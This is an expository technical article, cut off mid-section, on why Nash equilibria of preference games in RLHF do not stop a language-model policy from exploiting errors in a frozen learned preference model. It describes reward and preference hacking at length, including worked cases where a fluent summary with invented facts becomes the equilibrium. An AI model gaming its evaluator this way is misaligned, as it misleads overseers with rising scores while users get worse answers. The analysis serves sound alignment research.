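# Why Nash equilibria of preference games between policies do not prevent exploitation of the preference model

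## Preference models, games between policies, and reward hacking

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A program trained on many thousands of these comparisons, called a preference model, can estimate which of two new responses a person would choose. Training a language model on these estimates is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. One branch of that research treats the training as a game in which two language models answer the same prompt and the preference model picks the winner. The goal is to find a language model that no other can beat.

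Preference games are attractive because a policy at equilibrium wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy, including policies that nobody has built. But a preference model decides who wins, and researchers fit that model to a limited set of comparisons and usually freeze it before the game starts. Nothing in the definition of an equilibrium prevents the policy from exploiting the preference model, even if no other policy can beat it.

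### From comparisons to a policy

A *policy* assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt; here, the policy is a language model. The *true preferences*, P*, are the probabilities that the intended people would prefer one response to another. Because nobody has P*, researchers fit a *preference model*, P̂, to a sample of labelled pairs. Given a prompt and two responses, P̂ estimates the probability that a person prefers the first.

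In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind applied the whole procedure to summarising short texts. They built the preference model P̂ from a language model prompted to act as an expert rater choosing between two summaries. They converted one of its output numbers into a probability and trained the model to fit these probabilities to the labels from 92,820 human comparisons. On held-out pairs with high-confidence labels, P̂ matched the human choice about 78 percent of the time at its best. They then used P̂ to score the policies during training.

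In each training step, the program draws a prompt, the current policy and an opponent each write a response, and P̂ returns the probability that the policy's response is preferred. If that probability exceeds one half, the update makes the policy's response more likely, and otherwise less likely. A *KL penalty* of strength τ also discourages the policy from moving its probabilities away from those of the *reference policy*, μ, which is the model as it stood before this training. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Munos and colleagues justify the penalty partly on the grounds that P̂ may be more accurate on responses like those μ produces.

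The average of P̂ over prompts and over responses drawn from two policies π and π′ is the *win rate* of π against π′ under P̂, written P̂(π ≻ π′). With the penalty included, the first player in the *preference game* receives

P̂(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ),

so a player pays for its own distance from μ and collects for its opponent's. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Because one player's win is the other's loss, and the two players face identical rules, both can use the same policy at equilibrium. Some authors call that policy the minimax winner or the von Neumann winner. A policy that plays against itself wins half the time, which is why, without the penalty, an equilibrium policy has a win rate of at least 50 percent against any other, as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) puts it. The symmetry also permits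 *self-play*: a program can look for the equilibrium by training one policy against its own current or past versions.

The theory mostly takes the payoffs as given. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the analysis by Munos and colleagues assumes a known preference model. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, find that most analyses still assume a fixed and known game. The payoff in theory can be P*, but a training run like the one above uses P̂ instead. Munos and colleagues also describe a version without P̂, in which a person judges each pair as the policy generates it. This avoids bias from a learned judge but requires people to be available throughout training.

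### Training on a single score

The older and more common procedure uses a reward model, which gives every response one number. To connect numbers with comparisons, researchers use the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the difference between two scores fixes the preference probability:

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being preferred, and a lead of about 2.2 raises that probability to 90 percent. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, compare reward training with the preference game. Both first fit a model to the same labelled pairs with the same likelihood criterion. Reward training then looks for the policy with the highest average score minus the KL penalty, with no opponent. The preference game replaces the average score with a win rate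 against a policy that can also improve. This changes what kind of function the judge can be and what the policy optimises, but the judge is still a model fitted to the same labelled pairs. In the summarisation experiment, the preference model was only slightly more accurate, peaking at about 78 percent against 76 percent for a reward model of the same size.

The two objectives can favor different policies even when a single score fits the preferences perfectly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose scores are 0, log 2 and log 9. Suppose a policy may produce the best response only if it produces the worst one twice as often, a restriction that a strong KL penalty can approximate. Mixing the worst and best responses in that ratio gives an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the middle response, so reward training favors the mixture. But in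 direct comparisons, the middle response beats the mixture 50 times out of 99. This happens because a very high score can raise the average a lot but counts for at most one win in a comparison.

### Where cycles come from

The main reason for introducing games was a different one. Preferences are *cyclic* when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a population can have cyclic preferences although every person in it is perfectly consistent. Munos and colleagues show this with three kinds of people, in equal numbers, who rank three responses:

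- one group puts C above A and A above B;
- another puts B above C and C above A;
- the remaining group puts A above B and B above C.

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the row response to the column response.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
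| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

No set of scores can reproduce this table, since A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. If the table is treated as the payoffs of a game, the solution is a policy that gives each response a third of the time, which wins exactly half of its comparisons against any policy. A policy that always answers A loses two thirds of its comparisons to one that always answers C, and policies that always answer B or always answer C have the same weakness.

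Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, to defend that mixture because it never leaves a large part of the population consistently dissatisfied. A reward model has to break the tie, and in their view the noise in its training data determines how.

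A variant by Munos and colleagues shows how arbitrary this can get. They obtain the same table from three equal groups that each have a firm preference on only one pair: the first prefers A to B, the second B to C, and the third C to A. Suppose the first group shrinks to 30 percent of the population and the other two grow to 35 percent each. By Munos and colleagues' formula, the equilibrium policy then gives A and B 35 percent of the time each and C 30 percent. The policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward always gives B. If the first group instead grows to slightly more than a third, the reward-trained policy always gives A, while the equilibrium hardly changes.

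These constructed examples prove that cycles can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent, and Swamy and colleagues argue that one should expect some cycles across a large population of raters. The examples do not show how often cycles occur in the comparisons that laboratories actually collect. In every example, the table's entries are also assumed to be correct. The equilibrium is a good way to combine preferences that disagree, but it does not correct errors in measuring them, so if P̂ has a wrong entry, the game is solved with that entry.

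### The main methods

The best-known methods differ in the opponent and the judge they use. In Nash-MD, by Munos and colleagues, the current policy plays against a blend of itself and μ. MD stands for mirror descent, an optimisation technique that limits the size of each step. SPO (self-play preference optimization), by Swamy and colleagues, draws several responses from one policy, compares them with each other, and rewards each by its share of wins. Swamy and colleagues tested it on simulated control tasks and allow the judge to be either a person or a preference model trained on an existing dataset. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied self-play to chatbots in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, under the similar name SPPO. In each round, the policy from the last round generates responses, and PairRM, a ready-made preference model, judges them. PairRM has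 0.4 billion parameters, while the policy has 7 billion or more. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), at Microsoft, used GPT-4 as the judge and also added some of its own responses to the training data. Kaufmann and colleagues credit the original idea to a 2023 paper by Wang, Liu and Jin, which reduced the search for a von Neumann winner to an ordinary game with numerical rewards.

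### Reward hacking and preference hacking

*Reward hacking* occurs when training raises a measured score but worsens what the score was supposed to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal test for it. A pair consisting of a proxy reward and a true reward is hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward.

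Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic, it scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the latter. If the owner rewards it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no cleaning plan scores higher than one the owner prefers, even though the reward still omits the kitchen.

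Skalse and colleagues prove that, once a policy may randomise freely, a proxy passes their test only if it orders all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this is too restrictive to be useful, and that a definition should state how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking. The objection is fair if one wants to classify training runs, but the definition is still used to test whether optimising a proxy could ever go wrong. Li, Woo and colleagues adopt it for language models in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), averaging both rewards over prompts and responses. In their small example of hacking, a model trained on the sum of a reward for correctness and a reward for brevity answered a question about remainders with only a number, which was wrong.

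The test applies to preferences with little change. P̂ is hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that P̂(π′ ≻ π) is above one half and P*(π′ ≻ π) is below it, meaning that P̂ favors π′ but people prefer π. *Preference hacking*, a term that Gupta and colleagues use alongside reward hacking, occurs when training exploits such a reversal, so that the win rate rises under P̂ while the policy gets no better, or gets worse, under P*. Since preferences may be cyclic, "better" must be defined against a specific opponent, and the reference policy μ is the natural choice. It also provides the kind of threshold that *Correlated Proxies* requires. If people prefer the responses of μ to those of the trained policy more than half the time, the training has done harm, regardless of the win rate under P̂.

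In game theory, a policy's *exploitability* is how much an opponent could gain against it under the payoffs of the game. An equilibrium policy has zero exploitability, but this measure takes the preference model's judgments as final. It therefore does not show whether the policy wins by exploiting the preference model's errors.

Gupta and colleagues describe how preference hacking arises. P̂ can be badly wrong or unsure about responses unlike those in its training data. Optimisation finds regions where the estimated preference is spuriously high and shifts the policy's output towards them, and this affects the equilibrium policy as much as the reward-trained one. The KL penalty limits the shift only crudely, because it measures distance from μ, regardless of where P̂ is unreliable. A good fit to the observed comparisons does not rule out this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*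 (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, distinguishes that fit from what can be guaranteed about a reward model once it becomes the target of optimisation.

The standard measurement of the effect predates preference games. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Optimising against a small model first raised the large model's score and then lowered it. In these experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

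The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) mostly adds breadth and an account of causes. It covers feedback from people, AI judges and automatic checkers such as unit tests, and groups failures by what the policy exploits: surface features such as length, gaps in what the evaluator can distinguish, the evaluator's biases, or the test environment. It attributes all of these failures to three forces. The evaluator compresses a rich human objective into a simple signal, optimisation pushes the policy to where that signal is wrong, and the evaluator and policy adapt to each other over repeated training.

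A frozen P̂ cannot adapt, so the last of these forces is absent from the basic preference game. A pairwise judge can also represent cycles, which relaxes the compression in that respect but leaves the rest in place. Wang and colleagues give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score. If P̂ cannot tell such a pair apart, it gives each a probability of one half of beating the other and gives both the same probability of beating any third response, so no player can raise its win rate by supplying the valid proof instead of the fabricated argument.

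## What the equilibrium theorems prove

Leave the KL penalty aside for the moment, and write P(π ≻ π′) for the win rate of π against π′ under some set of preferences P. Munos and colleagues look for the policy that solves

max over π, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

The worst-case win rate of a policy π is its win rate against the opponent that beats it most often. The solution is the policy with the highest worst-case win rate, and that rate is always exactly one half.

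The first is antisymmetry: P(y ≻ y′) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y). It implies that a policy wins half of its comparisons with itself, so no policy can have a worst result above one half, since an opponent can always copy it. The second fact is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. When the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, as an average win rate is, max min equals min max. Call the common value v. Antisymmetry then gives

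v = max over π, min over π′ of [1 − P(π′ ≻ π)] = 1 − min over π, max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) = 1 − v,

and so v = 1/2. Some policy π* therefore has P(π* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 for every π′. The theorem needs policies that can randomise, since in the cyclic table above only the even mixture reaches one half.

Now put the learned judge P̂ in place of P. If P̂ is antisymmetric (one can make it so by averaging its verdicts over both orders of presentation), the same two lines prove that P̂(π* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 for every π′. P* appears nowhere in the statement or in the proof. A judge that always preferred the longer response would satisfy the conditions too, and its equilibrium policy would write the longest responses allowed. All that follows for people's preferences is

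P*(π* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − [P̂(π* ≻ π′) − P*(π* ≻ π′)].

The bracket is the amount by which P̂ overrates π* in this particular match, and the minimax theorem puts no limit on it.

The notation in the literature makes this easy to miss. Munos and colleagues first use P for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another, and later for the trained model. They note that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, fitting recovers the human probabilities, but only for responses that the policies that generated the training data can produce. They add that with finite data, the quality of the fit depends on how much data lies nearby.

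Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, distinguish the learned preference model P̂ from the true preferences P*. Their method draws N candidate responses from a base policy, uses P̂ to compare every pair, and solves the resulting N-by-N game exactly. They then measure the solution under P* by its *duality gap*, which is the highest win rate any opponent can reach against the policy minus the policy's lowest win rate. With enough samples, the gap for a prompt is at most 3εC. Here ε is the root-mean-square error of P̂ on pairs drawn from the base policy, and C is larger when other policies can more strongly favour responses that the base policy rarely gives. Both terms remain even though the method solves the game exactly. They also construct cases in which no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

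### Nash-MD: the last policy converges

The KL penalty changes the guarantee. The penalised game has a single equilibrium policy, π_τ*, which at least breaks even with every opponent once the penalties are counted. Rearranged, this means

P̂(π_τ* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π_τ*, μ) − τ KL(π′, μ).

The policy may now lose to an opponent that is further from μ. Against μ itself the last term is zero, so π_τ*'s win rate under P̂ must be at least 1/2 plus τ times its distance from μ. Since no win rate exceeds 1, that distance is at most 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, the limit is 62.5, which would allow a policy that always gives one response that μ gives about once in 10²⁷ attempts.

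Nash-MD finds this equilibrium in small steps. In round t, with step size η, it does the following:

1. It blends the current policy with μ by taking a weighted average of their log-probabilities, with weight ητ on μ.
2. It computes the win rate under P̂ of each possible response against this blend.
3. It multiplies each response's probability in the blend by exp(η × win rate) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

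The theorem bounds the distance from the equilibrium after each round:

KL(π_τ*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ*, π_t) + 2η².

With step size η, each round removes a fraction ητ of the remaining distance and adds at most 2η². If η shrinks as 2/(τ(t + 2)), the distance after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the last policy, whereas in older methods such as fictitious play, only the average of all past policies converges. Playing against that average would require storing many copies of a large language model.

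The proof assumes only that the preferences are antisymmetric and lie between 0 and 1, a bound that gives the 2η² term. It also uses the fact that π_τ* breaks even with the blend in the penalised game, which follows from the definition of an equilibrium. The proof therefore works for any such P̂, even one that predicts people's preferences badly.

Even as a statement about P̂, the theorem covers an idealised algorithm, which treats a policy as a table with a separate entry for every possible response and assumes exact win rates. The version for language models, Nash-MD-PG, takes gradient steps on sampled pairs and blends the two policies one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Munos and colleagues note that this blend differs from the theorem's and leave the difference to future work. The constants are also large. At τ = 0.008, 8/τ² is 125,000, so after the 10,000 steps of their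 experiments the bound would still be about 12.5. The theorem gives a reason to expect convergence in such a run but does not prove that it occurs.

### SPO and SPPO: the average policy converges

SPO rests on a general result about learning algorithms. Suppose an algorithm picks a policy in each round and then learns that policy's loss. The algorithm's *regret* after T rounds, Reg(T), is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single policy in hindsight. An algorithm is called no-regret if Reg(T)/T goes to zero as T grows. Ordinary gradient descent is an example.

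Researchers had long known that two no-regret learners playing each other approach an equilibrium on average. Swamy and colleagues prove that one learner is enough. If two learners start from the same policy, they face the same loss function because the preferences are antisymmetric, so they make the same update and face the same loss function again in the next round. Their policies therefore stay identical, and the second learner is redundant. The proof then adds the two learners' regrets. The losses they incurred cancel, since one player's loss is the other's gain, and the sum that remains is the duality gap of the average policy.

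The theorem shows that the average of the T policies is a 2Reg(T)/T-approximate minimax winner. Swamy and colleagues rescale preferences from −1 to 1. In terms of win rates, the bound means that no opponent beats the average policy more than 1/2 + Reg(T)/(2T) of the time. The theorem assumes that the set of policies contains all mixtures of its members and that the learner sees its full loss in every round, but Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to learners that see only individual comparisons.

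A corollary shows that if one policy beats every other by more than some margin, and no two of the others differ by more than that margin, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of the usual 1/√T. Swamy and colleagues offer this as reassurance that self-play is efficient when a best policy exists. It can be less reassuring with a learned judge, because if P̂ mistakenly rates one policy far above the rest, the corollary applies to that policy and self-play reaches it at the faster rate.

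When SPO runs on a P̂ fitted to a fixed dataset, the theorem holds for P̂. Swamy and colleagues suggest further research on handling uncertainty in learned preferences, and their experiments do not use a fixed dataset.

SPPO applies the same idea to language models with a specific no-regret algorithm, known as Hedge or multiplicative weights. Its update is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P̂(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t,

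where P̂(y ≻ π_t) is the win rate of response y against the current policy and Z_t rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Wu and colleagues prove that with a step size of order 1/√T, the average of the T policies has a duality gap of order 1/√T. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many rounds. The theorem assumes that in each round the language model can match the updated probabilities exactly, for every prompt and response. In practice, the program samples a few responses per prompt, estimates their win rates against each other, and trains the model so that the logarithm of each response's probability changes by η(P̂ − 1/2). Wu and colleagues call the source of the comparisons a preference oracle, which in their definition may be a human annotator or a language model. The proof is the same for both.

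### One update with an overrated response

An error in P̂ enters the policy through the SPPO update. Suppose a rare response y wins 90 percent of its comparisons with the current policy under P̂, although people would prefer it only 30 percent of the time. If the other responses are about equally good, they win about half of their comparisons, so Z is close to exp(η/2). The update then multiplies the probability of y by exp(0.9η)/exp(0.5η) = exp(0.4η). Under P*, the factor would have been exp(−0.2η). At η = 1, y becomes 49 percent more likely instead of 18 percent less likely. After ten such rounds, if y is still rare, its probability has grown about 55-fold.

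The ratio between two responses makes the role of the error plainer. In each round, the logarithm of π(y)/π(z) changes by

η [P̂(y ≻ π) − P̂(z ≻ π)].

If P̂ overestimates the win rate of y, the full error enters this sum, and it enters again in the next round. Errors in opposite directions on different responses do not cancel, because the update raises the probability of responses that P̂ overrates and lowers the probability of those it underrates. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) likewise argues that policy optimisation in general amplifies the preference model's errors instead of averaging over them.

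This has two limits. If P̂ overrates a response but still scores it clearly below one half, the response loses probability, but more slowly than it should. The practical program scores only the responses it samples, so the update cannot directly reward an exploit until it has been sampled.

As y becomes common, the opponent produces it too, and two copies of y tie, so y's win rate moves towards one half. Once y has no advantage under P̂, its probability stops growing, but nothing lowers it again. Any policy wins half of its comparisons with itself, so an engineer who watched only the self-play win rate would see no sign of the change.

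### What the opponent gains from an exploit

The opponent's payoff is P̂(π′ ≻ π), computed by the same preference model, so the opponent can gain only from weaknesses in π that P̂ penalises. Training against an opponent therefore need not expose the tricks π uses to exploit P̂.

Suppose P̂ wrongly prefers some response E to every other response. An equilibrium policy must win at least half of its comparisons against every opponent, including one that always gives E. Against that opponent, the policy ties when it gives E and wins less than half the time when it gives anything else, so it can average one half only by always giving E. The opponent therefore enforces the error instead of correcting it, and a policy that gave the responses people prefer would lose the game.

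Competition can remove an exploit E when P̂ rates some other response F above it. E might beat everything μ normally writes and still lose to F. A policy trained only against μ could then settle on E, but self-play would not. This is an advantage of games over training against a fixed opponent, and Munos and colleagues refer to it when they remark that a best response to μ may itself be open to exploitation. But F, like E, wins because P̂ rates it higher, so replacing E with F improves the policy for people only if they also prefer F.

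Neither player is rewarded for exposing a mistake. A response that plainly explained why E is wrong would earn a higher payoff only if P̂ preferred it to E, and by assumption P̂ does not. Formenti and colleagues, who describe the Nash methods as computing equilibria under a fixed preference model, change the payoff for this reason. In their game, one policy writes a response and a second policy writes an alternative. The second policy gains when several separately trained preference models disagree about which is better. The aim is to find comparisons worth sending to people for labels. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is only a proxy for error, since all the models may make the same mistake, but the second policy is at least rewarded for finding possible mistakes.

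Changing the order of moves while keeping the payoff does not prevent exploitation of the preference model. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) replaces simultaneous play with a sequential game, known in economics as a Stackelberg game, in which a Leader answers the prompt and a Follower sees that answer before writing its own. In training, the Follower's prompt contains the Leader's answer and an instruction to improve it. The Leader therefore needs an answer that does well against the best reply to it. One practical advantage is that, without penalties, the game has a solution in which neither player randomises. Another is that a user who dislikes the first answer can ask the Follower for another.

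The payoff is still one preference function, which the Leader maximises and the Follower minimises. In the example with E, the Follower's best reply to E is also E, which gives a tie. The Follower can answer anything else with E and win more than half the time, so the Leader gives E. The instruction to improve the answer becomes, in effect, an instruction to find whatever P̂ rates higher. Pásztor and colleagues list as a limitation that their approach, like the Nash approach, needs a well-specified and representative preference function, which can be hard to obtain for open-ended tasks.

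### Two meanings of "exploit"

Part of the confusion comes from vocabulary. As a formula, the exploitability of a policy π is

max over π′ of P̂(π′ ≻ π) − 1/2,

which is half the duality gap. When Pásztor and colleagues write that the Leader picks the "least exploitable action" in a preference cycle, they mean this. In a population made up of three groups with cyclic preferences, that action is the favourite of the largest group, because it loses least badly to the response that beats it.

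Exploitation of the preference model depends on the difference between P̂ and P*. For reward models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* expresses the true utility of a response as its learned reward plus an error term. Reward hacking moves the policy towards responses for which that term is large and negative. For pairwise preferences, the equivalent is P* = P̂ + error. The formula for exploitability contains only P̂, so it does not measure this error.

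A policy can therefore have either problem without the other. If P̂ reproduces the cyclic table perfectly, a policy that always answers A has an exploitability of one sixth, because it loses to C two thirds of the time, even though it exploits no error in P̂. A policy that always answers E has zero exploitability under P̂, but people may prefer almost any other answer to E.

Exploitability under P̂ and under P* can also move in opposite directions during training. If P̂ prefers E to everything else, the equilibrium is E, and a run that converges to it brings exploitability under P̂ to zero. The method would appear to be working while the responses got worse for people. Under P*, the same policy would have a large duality gap, because an opponent could easily beat it with ordinary responses. This is why Hosseini and colleagues need the judge's error in their bound, while the convergence theorems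 for Nash-MD, SPO and SPPO do not. Measuring the gap under P* requires human comparisons of the responses that the trained policy and its strongest opponents currently produce.

### Frozen judges and live comparisons

The same theorems can apply to human preferences if people supply the payoffs. In the version of the Nash method that asks people instead of P̂, each verdict enters the update as 1 if the person prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. A single verdict is noisy, but its average over randomly chosen people is the share who prefer the first response, so the theorem's P consists of the judgments of the people asked. If training drifts towards an odd new kind of response, people see that response in the next comparisons and can reject it, whereas a frozen P̂ gives the same output for it as it would have before training began.

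Swamy and colleagues show that it is possible to freeze the policy, collect a batch of pairs, and have people label them all together instead of after each pair. The no-regret guarantee still holds as long as the batch size stays below the order of √T, where T is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, √T is 100.

The main obstacle to using human judges is the number of comparisons. SPPO compares the sampled responses to each prompt with one another, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. Wu and colleagues used about 60,000 prompts. With five responses to each, comparing every pair would take 600,000 human judgments, more than six times the number of comparisons on which Munos and colleagues trained their summarisation judge. PairRM makes these judgments without human labour, which explains why researchers accept a frozen judge.

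Live comparisons remove the errors of a learned model, but the raters' own errors remain in the payoffs. The guarantee covers the people asked, under the conditions in which they answered, while P* refers to the intended people, who may be a different population or have more time to check a claim. If hurried raters tend to choose a confident summary over a correct one, the game rewards both players for confidence, and the equilibrium policy will produce confident summaries.

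## Calculated cases in which an error becomes the equilibrium

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary and a language model can write only three. The good one, g, is accurate and complete. The ordinary one, o, is accurate but misses the main point. The exploit, e, reads smoothly but contains invented facts. This game is small enough to solve by hand, so one can exactly compare a policy's win rates under P̂ and P*.

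The table gives invented numbers for people who check each summary against the source, and for two faulty preference models. Both models are exactly right about g and o but overrate e.

| Probability that | People (P*) | P̂ that ranks e first | Cyclic P̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| g beats o | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| e beats g | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| e beats o | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If the payoffs came from P*, the equilibrium policy would always write g, which people prefer to either alternative.

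### When P̂ ranks the exploit first

Under the first faulty model, the only equilibrium is to always write e, because g beats e only 45 percent of the time and o beats it only 40 percent.

The same holds for any number of responses. In social choice theory, a Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a Condorcet winner exists and no pair is exactly tied, always giving that response is the unique equilibrium. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states the result in voting terms. In this case, the maximal lottery, voting theorists' name for the equilibrium mixture, puts all its weight on one option.

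This policy has zero exploitability under P̂. Under P*, it beats g 5 percent of the time and o 10 percent of the time, so an opponent could win 95 percent of human comparisons by writing the good summary.

This happens even though P̂ favors e by only 5 points over g and 10 points over o, because the equilibrium gives a response that wins 51 percent of the time against every alternative the same probability as one that wins 99 percent. The result depends on which side of one half each estimate falls. If P̂ put e at 49 percent against both g and o, it would still overrate e by 44 and 39 points, but the equilibrium would be to write g every time.

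Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) count this as a strength in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*. They prove that the game returns the true Condorcet winner as long as the learned model picks the right majority in each pair, however inaccurate its probabilities are. In this example, g stays the equilibrium if P̂ picks the right majority when comparing g with o and with e, even if it is wrong about o against e. But P̂ must also pick the right majority between g and every other response that a policy could write, including kinds that nobody has labelled.

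A wrong majority also does not always do much harm. If people preferred g to e and o to e only 51 percent of the time each, an equilibrium at e would be only slightly worse for them. The harm is large when P̂ is slightly on the wrong side of one half and people's actual preference rates are far on the other side, as they are here.

A test set might not reveal the problem. If it contains only g and o, P̂ has no error on it. Even a test set drawn from the reference policy would reveal little. If μ generates e once in a thousand times, P̂ picks the wrong majority in only about 0.2 percent of pairs, those that compare e with another summary. This case combines a large error with poor coverage by μ, and Hosseini and colleagues show that no algorithm can approximate the true equilibrium well under those two conditions.

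### A cycle that exists only in P̂

The second faulty model differs in one entry, so that o now beats e 60 percent of the time. People's preferences contain no cycle, but under this P̂, g beats o, o beats e and e beats g.

One might hope that mixing would at least keep e rare. To find the weights, write each comparison as a margin over one half: 0.20 for g over o, 0.10 for o over e, and 0.05 for e over g. If the equilibrium uses all three responses, each must win exactly half of its comparisons with the mixture. A response that won more would give the opponent a reason to switch to it. If one won less and none won more, the mixture would win less than half against itself, which is impossible. Maimon (2025), in *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I*, gives this argument for symmetric zero-sum games in general. Here it yields three equations for the weights w:

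- for g, 0.20 w(o) = 0.05 w(e);
- for o, 0.10 w(e) = 0.20 w(g);
- for e, 0.05 w(g) = 0.10 w(o).

The solution is w(g) : w(o) : w(e) = 0.10 : 0.05 : 0.20. Each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. Dividing by the total of 0.35 gives 0.286 for g, 0.143 for o and 0.571 for e.

Every equilibrium must include all the responses. Each response on its own loses to another, and in a mixture of two, a policy would do better by always giving the one that beats the other. Geiger, Knebel and Frey (2018) make the same point about rock-paper-scissors games with unequal stakes in *Topologically robust zero-sum games and Pfaffian orientation*: all three strategies survive, whatever the margins.

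The exploit therefore gets more than half of the probability. The mixture wins exactly 50 percent against every response under P̂, but against g, people would prefer it

0.286 × 0.50 + 0.143 × 0.30 + 0.571 × 0.05 = 0.214,

or about 21 percent of the time. Against o the figure is 33 percent. This is better than always writing e, but a language model that wrote nothing except ordinary summaries would still beat it two times in three.

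An exploit's share of the output is a poor guide to how badly P̂ overrates it. The weight of e comes from the margin between g and o, the one comparison that P̂ has right. If people and P̂ both preferred g to o 95 percent of the time, e's weight would rise to 75 percent. If P̂ instead overrated e even more, preferring it to g 90 percent of the time, e's weight would fall to 29 percent and o's would rise to 57 percent, because o is the response that beats e.

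Correcting only some of the error helps somewhat. If o's win rate over e is corrected to its true value of 90 percent, P̂'s only remaining mistake is preferring e to g. The equilibrium policy then produces g 62 percent of the time and e 31 percent, and it still wins only about 35 percent of human comparisons with g.

Liu and colleagues regard mixed equilibria as a benefit, because a language model that varies its answers can preserve minority preferences. They also show that mixtures should be common if people's rankings vary enough. In a simulation with three responses, about 6 percent of the possible divisions of a population among the six rankings produced a cycle. As the number of responses grows, the probability that one of them is a Condorcet winner goes to zero in their models of random rankings. Their argument concerns P*, but an error in P̂ can produce a mixture in the same way,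 and one cannot tell from P̂ alone whether a mixture comes from people's preferences or from an error. In this example, one person in twenty prefers e to g, but the policy writes e more than half the time.

### When P̂ is a Bradley-Terry model

Now suppose that P̂ gives each summary a single score: 0 for o, 0.85 for g and 1.05 for e. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the same win rates as before for g over o (70 percent) and e over g (55 percent). They also determine the win rate for e over o, which is 74 percent.

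The response with the highest score beats every other response more than half the time, so it is a Condorcet winner under P̂ and the equilibrium policy always writes it. Reward training without a KL penalty maximises the policy's average score, a weighted average of 0, 0.85 and 1.05. That average is highest when all the weight is on e, so both methods end at the same exploit. Swamy and colleagues note more generally that when a reward function explains the preferences, the minimax winner is the optimal policy for that reward. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the two objectives select different policies, but it depends on restricting the policy. Without that restriction, both objectives select the response with a score of log 9.

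Shi and colleagues consider games that pay players some function of the preference probability instead of the probability itself. If the payoff is the log-odds, log(P̂/(1 − P̂)), then under a Bradley-Terry model it equals r(y) − r(y′), the player's score minus the opponent's. The player cannot affect the opponent's score, so it maximises its own. Ordinary reward training is therefore a preference game in which the opponent's policy does not change the player's best policy.

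When the comparisons do not fit a single score, the two methods can disagree, and either may come out better. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that reward training without a penalty selects the response with the highest Borda score, a voting-theory measure based on an option's average win rate against the others. Suppose hurried raters produced the numbers in the cyclic column, comparing each pair equally often. The average win rates are then 57.5 percent for g, 47.5 for e and 45 for o. A reward-trained policy would always write g, the best summary, while the equilibrium policy would write e 57 percent of the time.

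Different mistakes reverse the advantage. If the raters prefer g to o 70 percent of the time, g to e 55 percent, and e to o 99 percent, then g beats both alternatives and is the equilibrium. But e has the higher average win rate, 72 percent against 62.5, because it does so well against the weakest response, so reward training selects e. The game therefore protects against an exploit that gets its high score by beating poor responses by a wide margin, but not against one that narrowly beats the best response.

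### What the KL penalty changes

These examples leave out the KL penalty, which real training runs include. To see its effect, hold the opponent π′ fixed. The part of the payoff that the first player controls is

Σ π(y) P̂(y ≻ π′) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)).

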